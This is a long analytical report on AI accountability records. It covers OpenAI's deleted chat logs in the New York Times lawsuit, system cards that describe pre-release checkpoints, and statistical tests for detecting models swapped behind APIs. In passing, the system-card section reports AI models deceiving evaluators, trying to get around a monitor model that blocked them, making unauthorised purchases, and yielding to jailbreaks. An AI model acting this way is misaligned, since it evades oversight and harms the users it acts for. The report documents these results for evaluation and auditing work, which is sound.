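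Verbatim copying is also only part of the plaintiffs' claim. They say the deletions and substitutions left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched material from the web. A processing fault could have this effect if, for example, it tended to affect conversations with long web pages attached. Their expert's figures for the shortfall and the explanation of the fault are also redacted. The two other collections of logs that OpenAI later had to produce, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, contain no conversations of this kind, so the experts cannot use them to check the shortfall.

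OpenAI could have avoided much of this by freezing the conversations on the day the computer selected them. It could have recorded each conversation's identifier and hash and given an encrypted copy to a neutral custodian. For any conversation already lost, it could have left the entry blank and recorded the date, the reason for the loss and whether ChatGPT had used the web. The experts could then have calculated how much the missing conversations might change the answer.

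### Nineteen billion redactions

OpenAI first delivered the sample on 15 December 2025, while its appeal to Stein was pending. It had masked personal information using an AI tool with extra layers added, and it described the redactions as "intentionally robust". The tool made over 19 billion redactions, or about 950 for each of 20 million conversations. Wang, using a figure of 15.4 million logs, calculated more than a thousand each. At a hearing on 15 January 2026, she said the added layers had made the data "unusable", and that this was no excuse after months of fighting over the logs.

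Masking a single word can hide copied text from a copyright search. Suppose a search looks for runs of 12 identical words, and ChatGPT has repeated a 20-word sentence from an article exactly. If the redaction tool masks the tenth word, a name, the longest remaining run is ten words and the search misses the sentence. News articles contain many names and places, so heavy redaction is especially likely to hide the text the publishers are looking for. An examiner could measure the loss by running the same redaction tool over known articles and counting how many the search still detects.

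Redactions are visible, and the holder can undo them as long as the original exists. OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, a week before fact discovery ended. The plaintiffs say it still masks many of their names and web domains.

### What OpenAI could search

The dispute over deletion is partly about what OpenAI could have saved. The publishers had asked it to search each month's logs for their articles before deleting or compressing the logs. OpenAI said it could not, and Monaco said in a sworn declaration in May 2025 that the company had no way to search a large dataset of output logs for specific content, and that building one would take months and be very costly.

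His testimony in April 2026 gave more detail about an internal programme called Project Giraffe. According to the News Plaintiffs, by June 2023 its staff had assembled 78 million conversations and removed personal details from them. A separate set contained another 10 million. The project also had tools for testing whether ChatGPT was repeating its training material. The plaintiffs conclude that Monaco's declaration was false and that the dispute over sampling may have been unnecessary.

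OpenAI told the court that the Giraffe work addressed a different, though closely related, question, and that the collections were incomplete and unrepresentative. This argument has some merit, because searching 88 million conversations that engineers have already extracted is much easier than searching tens of billions in compressed storage. But Monaco had not limited his statement to the whole archive, and 78 million conversations are a large dataset by ordinary standards. Even if his answer was defensible on narrow grounds, it would have given Wang the wrong idea of what was possible.

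She has not yet ruled on whether OpenAI misled her, but she found that the company's objections and Monaco's answers at his first deposition had "impeded, delayed and frustrated the fair examination" of OpenAI, and she ordered a second deposition. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March she also ordered OpenAI to produce the 88 million logs, which date from before the company installed a filter against regurgitation.

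In May, OpenAI told the publishers that the set of 78 million logs had been available for inspection since April 2025 on the machine where they were examining training data. The publishers accuse OpenAI of hiding the set, but the company may have forgotten it was there. Either way, the publishers had access to a record without knowing what it was, and a label stating its source and purpose would have prevented months of argument.

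### OpenAI's case

The publishers wanted conversations from ChatGPT users who had no part in the lawsuit. These users had written about their health, work or families, and some had chosen a setting under which OpenAI promised to delete their conversations. The May 2025 order required OpenAI to keep those conversations anyway. OpenAI warned that storing them for longer would increase the harm from a data breach. De-identification reduces that harm but cannot remove it, because a person can be recognisable from what they wrote even after a tool has masked their name.

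OpenAI also argued that the demand was disproportionate. In its November objection to Stein, OpenAI (2025) said that more than 99.99% of the logs had nothing to do with the case. If so, fewer than 2,000 of the 20 million were relevant, and OpenAI had to hand over nearly 20 million unrelated private conversations so that the publishers could find them. But the publishers also need the irrelevant logs to calculate how often copying occurs. OpenAI's claim of 24 copies in 20 million would mean little if the company had delivered only the matches. OpenAI also objects that Wang and the Times relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million conversations in another lawsuit, which OpenAI says set no precedent.

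Privacy is a weaker argument against preserving the sample than against preserving everything. Once the parties had settled on the 20 million conversations, OpenAI could have let users delete the rest and kept only the selected ones, encrypted, until the case ended. About a million of those were apparently due for deletion. Keeping them would still have intruded on the privacy of the users who wrote them, but it would have affected far fewer people than the order of May 2025.

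Each side accuses the other of destroying evidence. In November 2024 the publishers complained that OpenAI's engineers had erased the publishers' programs and search results from a machine set up for inspecting training data. OpenAI says that the Times had asked for the change that wiped the folders, that the folders were on a temporary drive, and that the Times only had to run its searches again. OpenAI also says that the Times secretly deleted evidence of its own internal use of OpenAI's models, and that nobody disputed this in court.

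OpenAI filed its opposition to the sanctions motion in mid-August 2026. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) quotes its charge that the publishers want an "end run around proving their case". OpenAI said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on what it called one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports the company's argument that the publishers based their request on routine discovery practices and mischaracterised events.

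### Rule 37(e) and the question of intent

If a party carelessly loses electronic records for good, Rule 37(e) allows a judge to order only measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the harm to the other side. A judge can impose the most severe sanctions, including deciding the case against the party, only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. Gross negligence is not enough. In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), the federal appeals court that covers New York held that the judge need only find that this intent was more likely than not.

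The publishers infer that OpenAI intended to deprive them of evidence because it kept deleting logs while saying it could not search them, and continued after an explicit order. Some of this has innocent explanations. Users, not OpenAI, chose which chats to delete, and Wang had refused to order wholesale preservation in January 2025. The deletions after 13 May are harder to excuse, but a company may disobey an order because compliance is expensive, without wanting to hide what the records contain. On the public evidence, the publishers have a stronger case that OpenAI failed to take reasonable steps than that it acted with intent.

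The plaintiffs also rely on Rule 37(b), which covers disobedience of court orders and does not require that intent. They ask the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample of 20 million, but to let them use it to show how ChatGPT works. They also want the court to treat as established that the logs show "substantial and systematic" regurgitation and use of their articles, to instruct the jury accordingly, and to make OpenAI pay their costs.

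Barring OpenAI from citing the sample would fit the harm fairly closely, since a company should not benefit from a count that its own deletions may have lowered. The proposed finding goes further. An intact sample would probably not have shown "substantial and systematic" verbatim copying unless the deleted conversations were very different from the rest. For articles fetched from the web, the public evidence does not show what an intact sample would have contained.

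No ruling on the motion had been reported by late November 2026. OpenAI's own list of court filings included none as of 25 November, though OpenAI would have little reason to list a ruling against it. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Stein had not decided the fair use question by 2 November. He could therefore be weighing OpenAI's figure of 24 copies before anyone has ruled on whether OpenAI may use the sample.

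## System cards that describe a different version of the model

For many customers, journalists and regulators, a model's public system card is the main evidence that the developer tested the model before selling it. Some tests take weeks, and engineers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so a card published on launch day can report tests of a version that customers never receive.

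The best-documented case is o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December 2024. It was one of the first "reasoning" models, trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers.

### The card of 5 December 2024

OpenAI (2024) published the *OpenAI o1 System Card* on the day it launched o1. One group of tests measured behaviour, such as whether o1 refused harmful requests, resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) or made up facts. Another group, under the company's Preparedness Framework, measured dangerous abilities such as hacking and helping to create biological weapons. These tests had higher stakes because OpenAI's rules allowed it to release a model only if the model's risk, with safeguards in place, was "medium" or lower. OpenAI rated o1 medium overall and low for cybersecurity.

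Readers had to work out which version each result came from. Early in the card, OpenAI wrote that the results applied to "the full family of o1 models" and that figures for the production model might vary slightly. On page 13 it said that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for catastrophic risks, had evaluated "an earlier checkpoint". Two pages later it called the model in the Preparedness tests "near-final". It named no version for the refusal and jailbreak tests.

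Oddly, o1 did worse than its predecessor, o1-preview, in capture-the-flag contests, where the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. It solved 13% of the college-level tasks and 13% of the professional ones, while o1-preview had solved 25% and 16%. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions.

*The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, a post from that month by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a social media exchange about these scores. The analyst Dylan Patel had concluded that o1 was worse than the preview in many ways. An OpenAI employee who posts as "Roon" replied that some of the benchmarks "were not run on the release version of o1", and that the released model followed instructions better than the checkpoint used in the Preparedness tests. Mowshowitz asked OpenAI on 11 December which results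 applied to the released model, and had no substantive answer two days later.

### The list added two weeks later

In the web version of the card, OpenAI (2024) named two checkpoints, o1-near-final-checkpoint and o1-dec5-release, and stated which tests were run on each. A footnote dates this passage to 19 December.

| Test | Version according to the original card | Version according to the added list |
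|---|---|---|
| Refusals, jailbreaks, made-up facts | Not specified | o1-dec5-release |
| Preparedness tests | "Near-final" | o1-near-final-checkpoint |
| Red teaming by outsiders, who try to provoke harmful behaviour | "Various snapshots", October to early December | o1-near-final-checkpoint |
| Monitoring of o1's written reasoning for deception | Answers from o1-preview | o1-dec5-release |

The last two rows don't match. The original card describes several snapshots for the red teamers, but the list has only one. The appendix to the web version also uses a third name, "o1-redteam", for the model that the evaluation group Apollo Research tested. That may be another label for the near-final checkpoint, but OpenAI did not explain it. According to the list, the chain-of-thought safety tests used the released model, but in both versions of the card, the section on those tests still describes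 running the deception monitor on answers from o1-preview. The finding that 0.17% of "o1's responses" were deceptive therefore seems to come from the older model.

The dates are also incomplete. The top of the web page still reads "Updated: December 5, 2024", two weeks before the footnoted addition. One entry in its reference list gives an access date of 21 December, so OpenAI must have edited the page at least once more after adding the list. The list was already out of date as a guide to the current product when it appeared, because OpenAI had launched an improved o1 on 17 December that, according to a footnote, the card doesn't cover.

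Even so, the list corrects mistakes that Mowshowitz, a careful reader, had made. He noticed that o1 did no better than o1-preview at refusing harmful requests, and thought this was because OpenAI had tested a different checkpoint. According to the list, OpenAI ran those tests on the released model. The released o1 did score slightly lower than o1-preview on the harder set of requests, at 92% against 93.4%. Mowshowitz also assumed that METR had tested the final o1, although the original card contradicted this. His claim that the card was largely not about o1 was too strong, but the original card made it hard to tell which parts described o1.

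### The argument from an unchanged base model

OpenAI gives a short justification for relying on the earlier results. It says that between the near-final checkpoint and the release, it kept the same base model and made "incremental post-training improvements", including better instruction following and formatting, and that it "determined" the earlier results still applied. The base model is the product of the first and largest stage of training, which uses huge amounts of text and other data. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves and, in o1's case, how it reasons.

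This argument is fairly good for multiple-choice questions about biology, because a model that can't identify the right laboratory method won't learn it from a few days' training on how to format its answers. It is weaker for long tasks that require software tools, where a model can fail by mistyping a command or ignoring an instruction. METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw in o1 were probably spurious in this way. OpenAI itself blamed o1's low hacking scores on poor instruction following, which it then improved before release in a change it called incremental.

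Two versions of a model like o1 could also differ a lot even if they share the same base model. OpenAI attributes o1's reasoning ability to large-scale reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward that comes after the base model is trained. A few more days of this training may matter very little, but an unchanged base model isn't evidence of that.

Roon defended this by saying that the Preparedness tests are meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous, not to show off its best performance. Mowshowitz replied that this makes the mismatch worse. If the released model is more capable than the one OpenAI tested, the test gives only a lower bound on its abilities, while a decision to release needs an upper bound. OpenAI accepted part of this point in the card by calling its Preparedness results a lower bound for potential risks.

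The low cybersecurity rating may still have been correct. OpenAI had also rated o1-preview low, so o1 could have caught up with the preview on every hacking task without changing category. But Roon described the released o1 as better than the preview "in every meaningful way", and the card contains no hacking score for a model that fits that description.

Government testers were more careful about what they claimed. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested o1 before launch and published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* on 18 December. The version they tested had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so they adjusted the prompts and added simple ways for it to recover from errors. It then solved 45% of the US institute's 40 hacking challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model. It solved 36% of the UK institute's "apprentice" tasks, against 46% for the best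 comparison model. The institutes warned that a version that handled tools better might score higher, and they made no claims about other versions. But they didn't publish a checkpoint name, so a reader can't match their results to either name on OpenAI's list.

### The o3-mini card

Eight weeks after the o1 launch, OpenAI (2025) published a system card for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. Near the front, the card names two versions, o3-mini-near-final-checkpoint and the launched o3-mini, and states that only the red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants used the earlier one. The red teaming section repeats this, so someone who reads only that section won't be misled about which version was tested.

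The split makes practical sense because OpenAI can repeat an automated test overnight, but has to start one with human participants well before launch. On 4 January, for example, the security company Gray Swan opened the near-final o3-mini to the public for jailbreaking, and 3.6% of attacks succeeded. OpenAI judged that its risk recommendations based on the earlier checkpoint remained valid. As with o1, it cited the unchanged base model and the small size of the changes, and did not say how large a change would have made it repeat the work.

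The o3-mini card also shows how much a model can change under one name. Both cards include GPT-4o, then OpenAI's general-purpose model, for comparison. In one test, the model plays a maths tutor told not to reveal an answer, and a user tries to trick it into doing so. When the instructions were in the system message, which takes priority over what the user types, GPT-4o passed 33% of the time in the December card and 62% in the January one. OpenAI disclosed in a note in the January card that it had trained GPT-4o in between to respect that priority. Both figures are correct, but a spreadsheet that listed them under "GPT-4o" would not show that they came from different versions of the model.

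### Two benchmark scores from 2025

Mismatches also affect the scores that companies use to advertise a model. On the LMArena website, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site ranks the models by these votes. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417, which ranked second. This was a substituted record, because the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version that people could download came 32nd when LMArena tested it a few days later. Meta had disclosed the difference in its announcement, but LMArena said the company should have made it clearer that the entry was customised to appeal to voters.

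OpenAI's o3 is a less clear-cut case. In December 2024, four months before releasing the model, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%, a gap too large to be explained by chance. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing time or better supporting software, and pointed out that the two tests used different sets of problems, 180 in one and 290 in the other. OpenAI staff said that they had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use. With several possible causes, the two scores don't show how much of the drop came from the model itself, but the December figure was still a poor guide to what customers would get.

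### What it takes to carry a result forward

A developer can't repeat every test after every small change, and shouldn't have to. But if it applies an old result to a new version, it should give readers enough information to check its reasoning for doing so.

A system card should start by identifying both the checkpoint that was tested and the one that was released, each with an identifier that is never reused. "Near-final" is too vague because it could describe several checkpoints. A hash of the model's parameters would be better, although proving that a particular result came from those parameters takes further cryptography. The identifier should also cover the standing instructions, tools and safeguards around the model, because changing any of them can change the score.

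The list of changes between the two versions comes next, with each change linked to the tests it could affect. For o1, these links would have made the hacking contests and METR's long tasks a higher priority than the biology questions.

The developer should repeat those tests on the version it intends to release. For tests with human participants, a small repeat may have to be enough. OpenAI's statement about o1 does not mention a repeated hacking test.

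Last, it needs to set a tolerance, the largest change it will accept before discarding the old result. It should do this before seeing the new scores, since almost any difference can look small afterwards. The tolerance should also account for direction, because the concern is a rise in dangerous abilities or a fall in refusals.

In an invented example, a near-final model succeeds in 13% of attempts at a set of hacking tasks, the release candidate succeeds in 14%, and the developer will tolerate a rise of up to five percentage points. If each model made *n* independent attempts, the standard error of the difference is √(0.13 × 0.87/*n* + 0.14 × 0.86/*n*). With 100 attempts each, that is 4.8 points, so the 95% range for the true change runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 10. That range includes a rise twice as large as the developer would accept, even though the scores differ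 by only one point. With 1,000 attempts each, the range runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 4, so the developer can still rely on the near-final model's result. About 560 attempts each would be just enough to rule out a rise of more than five points.

Detecting rare failures takes more trials. If a model never misbehaves in *n* independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence. A developer that tolerates one failure in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, and the result applies only to the situations tested.

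A company should have to meet the same standard of evidence whether it claims that a model has changed too much for a bad result to still apply or too little to invalidate a good one. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, for example, Anthropic reported that Apollo Research had found a high rate of deception in an early snapshot and advised against releasing it. Anthropic said that it had since largely fixed the problem.

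### Versions and corrections in late 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, opens with a dated change log, which the o1 card lacked. One of its six entries for September records that OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had set up the original runs wrongly. The same notice appears beside the corrected figures but doesn't include the old ones, so a reader who never saved the first version can't tell whether the scores went up or down. In another entry, OpenAI reports removing a chart "to reduce confusion" but doesn't show the chart.

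OpenAI handled a change to its alignment tests better, by leaving the original results in the main text and putting the new ones in an appendix. One of these tests checks whether a model tries to get around a second model that has just blocked its action. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, tried this in 5% of runs on the original test and 7.3% on the updated one. The model may have changed too, because OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions of them. Readers who see both figures at least know not to treat them as one series.

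The card often describes test conditions precisely. OpenAI reports results for one set of simulated office tasks with and without the standing instructions that tell the model when to ask the user for permission. GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended harm, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of cases without those instructions and 8.0% with them. For Astra the rates were 3.4% and 3.0%. If the card gave only one figure for Sol and didn't say whether the instructions were used, that figure could be off by a factor of more than two for a customer with a different setup.

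OpenAI is vaguer about which version of Astra the outside testers had. Apollo evaluated a "near-final, representative version" over three days. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, used "pre-release" checkpoints, including one trained not to refuse requests. These descriptions are informative, but they don't identify the exact versions tested. For some benchmarks, the card specifies the version of the test more exactly than the version of the model. Readers would also need a comparison with the released model to confirm that Apollo's version was "representative".

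In one experiment, the version problem was in the software under attack. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used browser, which it did after 29 hours. Experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, which put the result in doubt. OpenAI then had Astra adapt the attack to the public release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

OpenAI now keeps older cards on the same website, where they can acquire errors long after launch. The card for o3 and o4-mini carries a notice that the system is no longer in production, which helps prevent readers from mistaking a stale record for a current one. But OpenAI gives the card's publication date as 1 March 2024, which must be wrong, because the card compares o3 with o1, which came out nine months later. A section labelled as an addition of 24 April 2026 introduces its tests as an assessment of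 "GPT-5.2 Thinking", a later model, but then discusses results for o3. Somebody probably copied the introductory sentence from another card, though the label at least shows that it was not part of the original.

A company's change log includes only the edits that the company chooses to list, so it helps if outsiders keep copies. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company web pages, stored versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 card page from 2 and 5 September 2026, each with a time and a hash. Only some links had changed between the two. Its copy of the page for GPT-5.5, another OpenAI model, preserves a note that OpenAI updated that card on 24 April 2026, the day after publication. Similar copies of the Astra card from before and after 22 September would let anyone work out the size of the HealthBench correction.

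## Models swapped behind an API, and tests that detect it

OpenAI could at least compare the tested and released versions of o1 because it had both, but a customer who uses a model through an API has only the model name they requested and the text that comes back. The provider may be the model's developer, a cloud company that hosts an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), or a reseller that forwards requests to another provider. Smaller models cost less to run, so a provider can profit by answering with one and billing for the model it advertised. It may also swap models without meaning to deceive, for instance by rerouting requests when its servers are busy.

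A swap also spoils any record made through the API. If a researcher tests "GPT-5" through a reseller that serves a different model, the published results are a substituted record, and the researcher may never find out.

### Why the text does not identify the model

Asking a model what it is does not reliably reveal a swap. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that several open-weight models usually gave the right family and developer when asked, but answered questions about their size or numerical precision correctly less than 5% of the time. A provider can also instruct a model to give a false name. When the researchers added a hidden instruction to claim to be Meta's Llama, models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba generally did so.

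Comparing replies word for word also fails, even without random sampling. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to Llama and Gemma models on commercial services, with the software set to always choose the most likely next piece of text. The replies never exactly matched those from copies the researchers ran on their own machines, probably because of differences in software and hardware.

Honest providers also make choices that change the text, and they seldom document them:

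- The temperature sets how far the random draw spreads beyond the likeliest words.
- Cut-offs exclude unlikely words altogether, and penalties make words that have already appeared less likely to recur.
- A system prompt is a standing instruction that the provider adds to every request.
- Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits, such as 8 or 4 instead of 16. This saves memory and slightly changes the model's probabilities.
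- The program that runs the model can change its output even when the parameters and settings stay the same. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, isolated this effect by running five open-weight models on five such programs.

Such changes are common. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) scanned 75 endpoints (each is one model as offered by one provider) on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers. They compared the length of each request as sent with the length the provider reported, and found that 44% of the endpoints departed from the model's official format, in some cases because the provider had inserted a hidden system prompt.

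An auditor therefore has to ask whether any ordinary way of serving the claimed model could have produced the replies. The false-alarm rate of a test for this is how often it flags an honest service, and its power is how often it flags a service that is swapping models.

### The shadow API audit

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, including in countries where the developers do not offer them. The paper first appeared in March 2026 and covers tests from September to December 2025.

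The team began with code published alongside papers at two 2024 conferences. Of 92 projects that called a language model through an API, 21 used at least one shadow service. The team then searched GitHub for those services' web addresses and found more papers and services, bringing the total to 17 services and 187 papers. Of the papers, 116 had passed peer review. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services.

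The researchers then tested eight models at each of three services, or 24 endpoints. They used LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of questions, turns the answers into a numerical fingerprint and finds the nearest fingerprint in a library of known models. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) had fingerprints nearest to a model other than the one advertised. Another three matched the right model, but their fingerprints were unusually far from its fingerprint in the library.

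The latest version of the paper is more cautious about these results than version 2, which offered "concrete evidence of model substitution". Zhang and colleagues now write that some fingerprints are consistent with substitution, and that the wider set of anomalies shows that the endpoints are inconsistent without identifying what they run. They still call it a deceptive claim when a service sells one model and the fingerprint matches another. They now also report testing their methods on endpoints whose true model they knew. LLMmap raised a false alarm in 3% of decisions and missed 5% of swaps. At that false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance does not explain eleven alarms. But the test covered only three models, on the team's own test bed, and the false-alarm rate could be higher for resellers with unusual settings.

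In six of the eleven failures, the nearest match was a weaker model than the one advertised. For example, two services sold DeepSeek's reasoning model but returned answers that resembled its ordinary chat model. In four others, the nearest match was a newer or larger model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which is hard to explain as a cost-saving measure. In the last, it was another release from the same DeepSeek line.

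At two services, the fingerprints of the "GPT-5" endpoints were closest to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, but this match is among the least certain results. The endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics contest, and a model that small would be expected to score much lower. Their fingerprints were also a poor match for GLM-4, at distances of 21 and 24, while the official GPT-5 was 13 from its own library entry. If the true model is missing from the library, the nearest entry will be a different model. The evidence that these endpoints did not behave like OpenAI's GPT-5 is stronger than the evidence that they ran GLM-4.

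A service can pass a fingerprint check and still deliver worse results than the official API. All three services passed the check for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model's accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37% through them, compared with 84% through Google's own API. The team guesses that the services ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short.

### Model equality testing

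LLMmap tries to name the model. Other tests ask only whether an API and a trusted copy of the claimed model behave alike. In *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), the auditor sends the same prompts to both, collects several replies to each prompt and compares the two collections. To score the similarity of two replies, the software lines them up and counts the positions at which they agree. It then computes

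distance = (average similarity within the API's replies) + (average similarity within the copy's replies) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups).

If both groups come from the same source, replies are as similar across groups as within them, and the distance is close to zero. To set a threshold, the auditor shuffles the labels "API" and "copy" many times and recomputes the distance each time. If the original distance is greater than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor counts it as a difference. This fixes the false-alarm rate at 5% if the API and the copy use identical settings.

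The test had a median power of 77.4% against models that Gao and colleagues had quantised or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern), using an average of ten replies to each of 25 prompts. It caught every swap between different models except within the Llama family, where power fell to about 75% for some pairs. In summer 2024 the team tested 31 Llama endpoints at nine companies, for less than a dollar per audit, and flagged 11.

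A flag did not necessarily mean that a company had swapped the model, since quantisation or a wrong setting could have the same effect. But some differences were large. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

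Because the test counts matching character positions, it is sensitive to trivial changes. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found one service that dropped the space at the start of each reply, which moved every later character one place to the left. The test flagged that service in every trial before they restored the space and in 21% of trials afterwards.

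### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu and colleagues proposed a test that depends less on exact wording. For each prompt, the auditor takes one reply from the API and 100 from a trusted copy of the model, then uses the copy to score them all. At each point in a reply, the copy ranks the possible next words by likelihood, and the reply's score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the words it used. The auditor records where the API reply's score falls among the other 100, as a fraction between 0 and 1.

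If the API runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to fall anywhere, so over many prompts the fractions should spread evenly. With *n* fractions sorted from the smallest, *r*₁, to the largest, *r*ₙ, the test measures unevenness as

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ (*r*ᵢ − (2*i* − 1)/(2*n*))².

The second term inside the brackets is where the *i*-th fraction would lie if the fractions were evenly spaced. A large ω² means the fractions bunch together, so the auditor flags the service.

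The researchers measured the test's average power as the share of swapped replies rose from none to all. Against 4-bit versions of three models, average power ranged from 0.39 to 0.64, higher than that of model equality testing each time. Against a hidden prompt that disabled the model's refusals, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. But against the 8-bit versions of two of the three models, it was about 0.05, no better than the false-alarm rate.

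A customer who receives an 8-bit version of a model may lose little quality, since Cai and colleagues found that 8-bit models generally scored about as well on benchmarks as the originals. But a safety report on the original describes different parameters, and in this case the customer cannot detect the difference from the output text.

The test works only for open-weight models, because the auditor needs a copy of the model to score the replies. Zhu and colleagues also did not try it against a provider that knew how the test worked.

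### Tool choices as a fingerprint

Hidden system prompts can cause both tests to flag a model that hasn't been swapped. Wang and colleagues took five small open-weight models and changed only the system prompt, trying three versions: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant", and a customer-service instruction of about 50 tokens (words or parts of words). Model equality testing flagged 10 of the 15 cases and the rank-based test flagged 8, all of them false alarms because the models were unchanged. With the single space, model equality testing flagged three of the five models.

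Their own method, AgentProv, compares models by the tools they choose and ignores the wording of their replies. It is for agents that call tools such as a calendar or an email program, where an API may return only the tool call and no text. The auditor asks the model to do something simple, such as schedule a meeting, and offers it several tools that would do the job equally well. Models acquire stable preferences among such tools in training. The auditor shuffles the order of the tools and keeps their descriptions similar, so that neither affects the choice. The auditor runs 20 such tasks 50 times each and tabulates how often the model picks each tool. The test statistic is the squared distance between the API's table and the reference model's. Shuffling which results are labelled as the API's and which as the reference model's shows how large that distance could be by chance.

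AgentProv told apart all 630 pairs of 36 open-weight models and never flagged a model compared with itself. The two older tests also separated every pair, but they raised more false alarms in the system-prompt experiment. AgentProv raised a false alarm in one of 15 cases (7%), against 67% and 53% for the older tests. With so few cases, its true rate could be as high as 32%, even if the cases were independent. The five models in that experiment also had fewer than two billion parameters each, far smaller than the models most customers pay for.

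Results from real services are harder to interpret because only the providers know whether they swapped models. Of nine OpenRouter endpoints for open-weight models, AgentProv passed seven, the rank-based test passed two, and model equality testing passed one. AgentProv may have avoided false alarms or missed real swaps.

### API-TAIL

A provider can also send only some requests to a substitute model, which weakens any test of average behaviour. If a share ρ of the replies comes from the substitute, the average moves a fraction ρ of the way towards the substitute's behaviour, and the squared distance is ρ² of what full substitution would produce. At 10% substitution, that is only 1%. When Wang and colleagues mixed GPT-4o with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, AgentProv no longer flagged the mixture once half the requests reached the genuine model.

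In October 2026, Mei, Tian and colleagues at TokenRhythm Technologies proposed looking for individual odd replies instead. Their paper, *API-TAIL*, is based on the idea that an honest provider's settings shift all its replies together, while a substitute model adds a few replies that would be strange from the claimed model at any setting. The audit has four steps.

1. **Score each reply.** The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives it, so an unlikely token has a high surprisal. For a reply of *L* tokens, the score at temperature *T* is z(*T*) = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σσₜ²). Here *s*ₜ is the surprisal of token *t*, *H*ₜ is the average surprisal the model would produce at that point, σₜ² is its variance, and the sums run over all *L* tokens. If the model would produce a total surprisal of 40 on average, with a standard deviation of 4, a reply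 with a total of 54 has a z of 3.5.
2. **Align the temperature.** The auditor does not know the provider's settings, so the software tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01. It keeps the one at which the z scores of the whole batch add up to as near zero as possible.
3. **Count the odd replies.** The count is the number of replies whose z is still above 3.
4. **Compare the count with a calibrated threshold.** Beforehand, the auditor runs the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with different temperatures, penalties, system prompts and precisions, and simulates 2,000 honest audits for each. For each configuration, the software finds the count that 95% of honest audits do not exceed. The highest of these is the threshold, and a service with a larger count fails.

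If the scores followed a bell curve exactly, a sample of 200 honest replies would contain a z above 3 only about a quarter of the time. The thresholds in the main experiments were between 5 and 8, so honest settings evidently disturb the scores considerably even after the alignment.

Mei and colleagues tested the method on 26 endpoints that they classed as plain and honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and 9 serving Gemma-4-31B. They used short replies of up to 30 tokens at a fixed temperature, and long ones of up to 400 tokens at each provider's default settings. The highest false-alarm rate at any Qwen endpoint was 3.5% for short replies and 0.2% for long ones; at any Gemma endpoint, it was 0.3% for short replies and 6.9% for long ones. The team judged honesty from the providers' own information and a brief check of the temperature setting, so a provider that was already swapping models in a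 way the test cannot detect would have counted as honest.

To measure power, they mixed real replies from substitute models into replies from the claimed one. With 200 requests and 10% of them swapped, power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with a median of 99%. Under the same calibration, the two older tests had zero power against the main substitutes at this rate. For Gemma, API-TAIL detected all three substitutes in 89% to 100% of audits. The results for Qwen3.8-27B varied much more:

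| Substitute for Qwen3.8-27B | Power, short replies | Power, long replies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a sibling with a different design | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |

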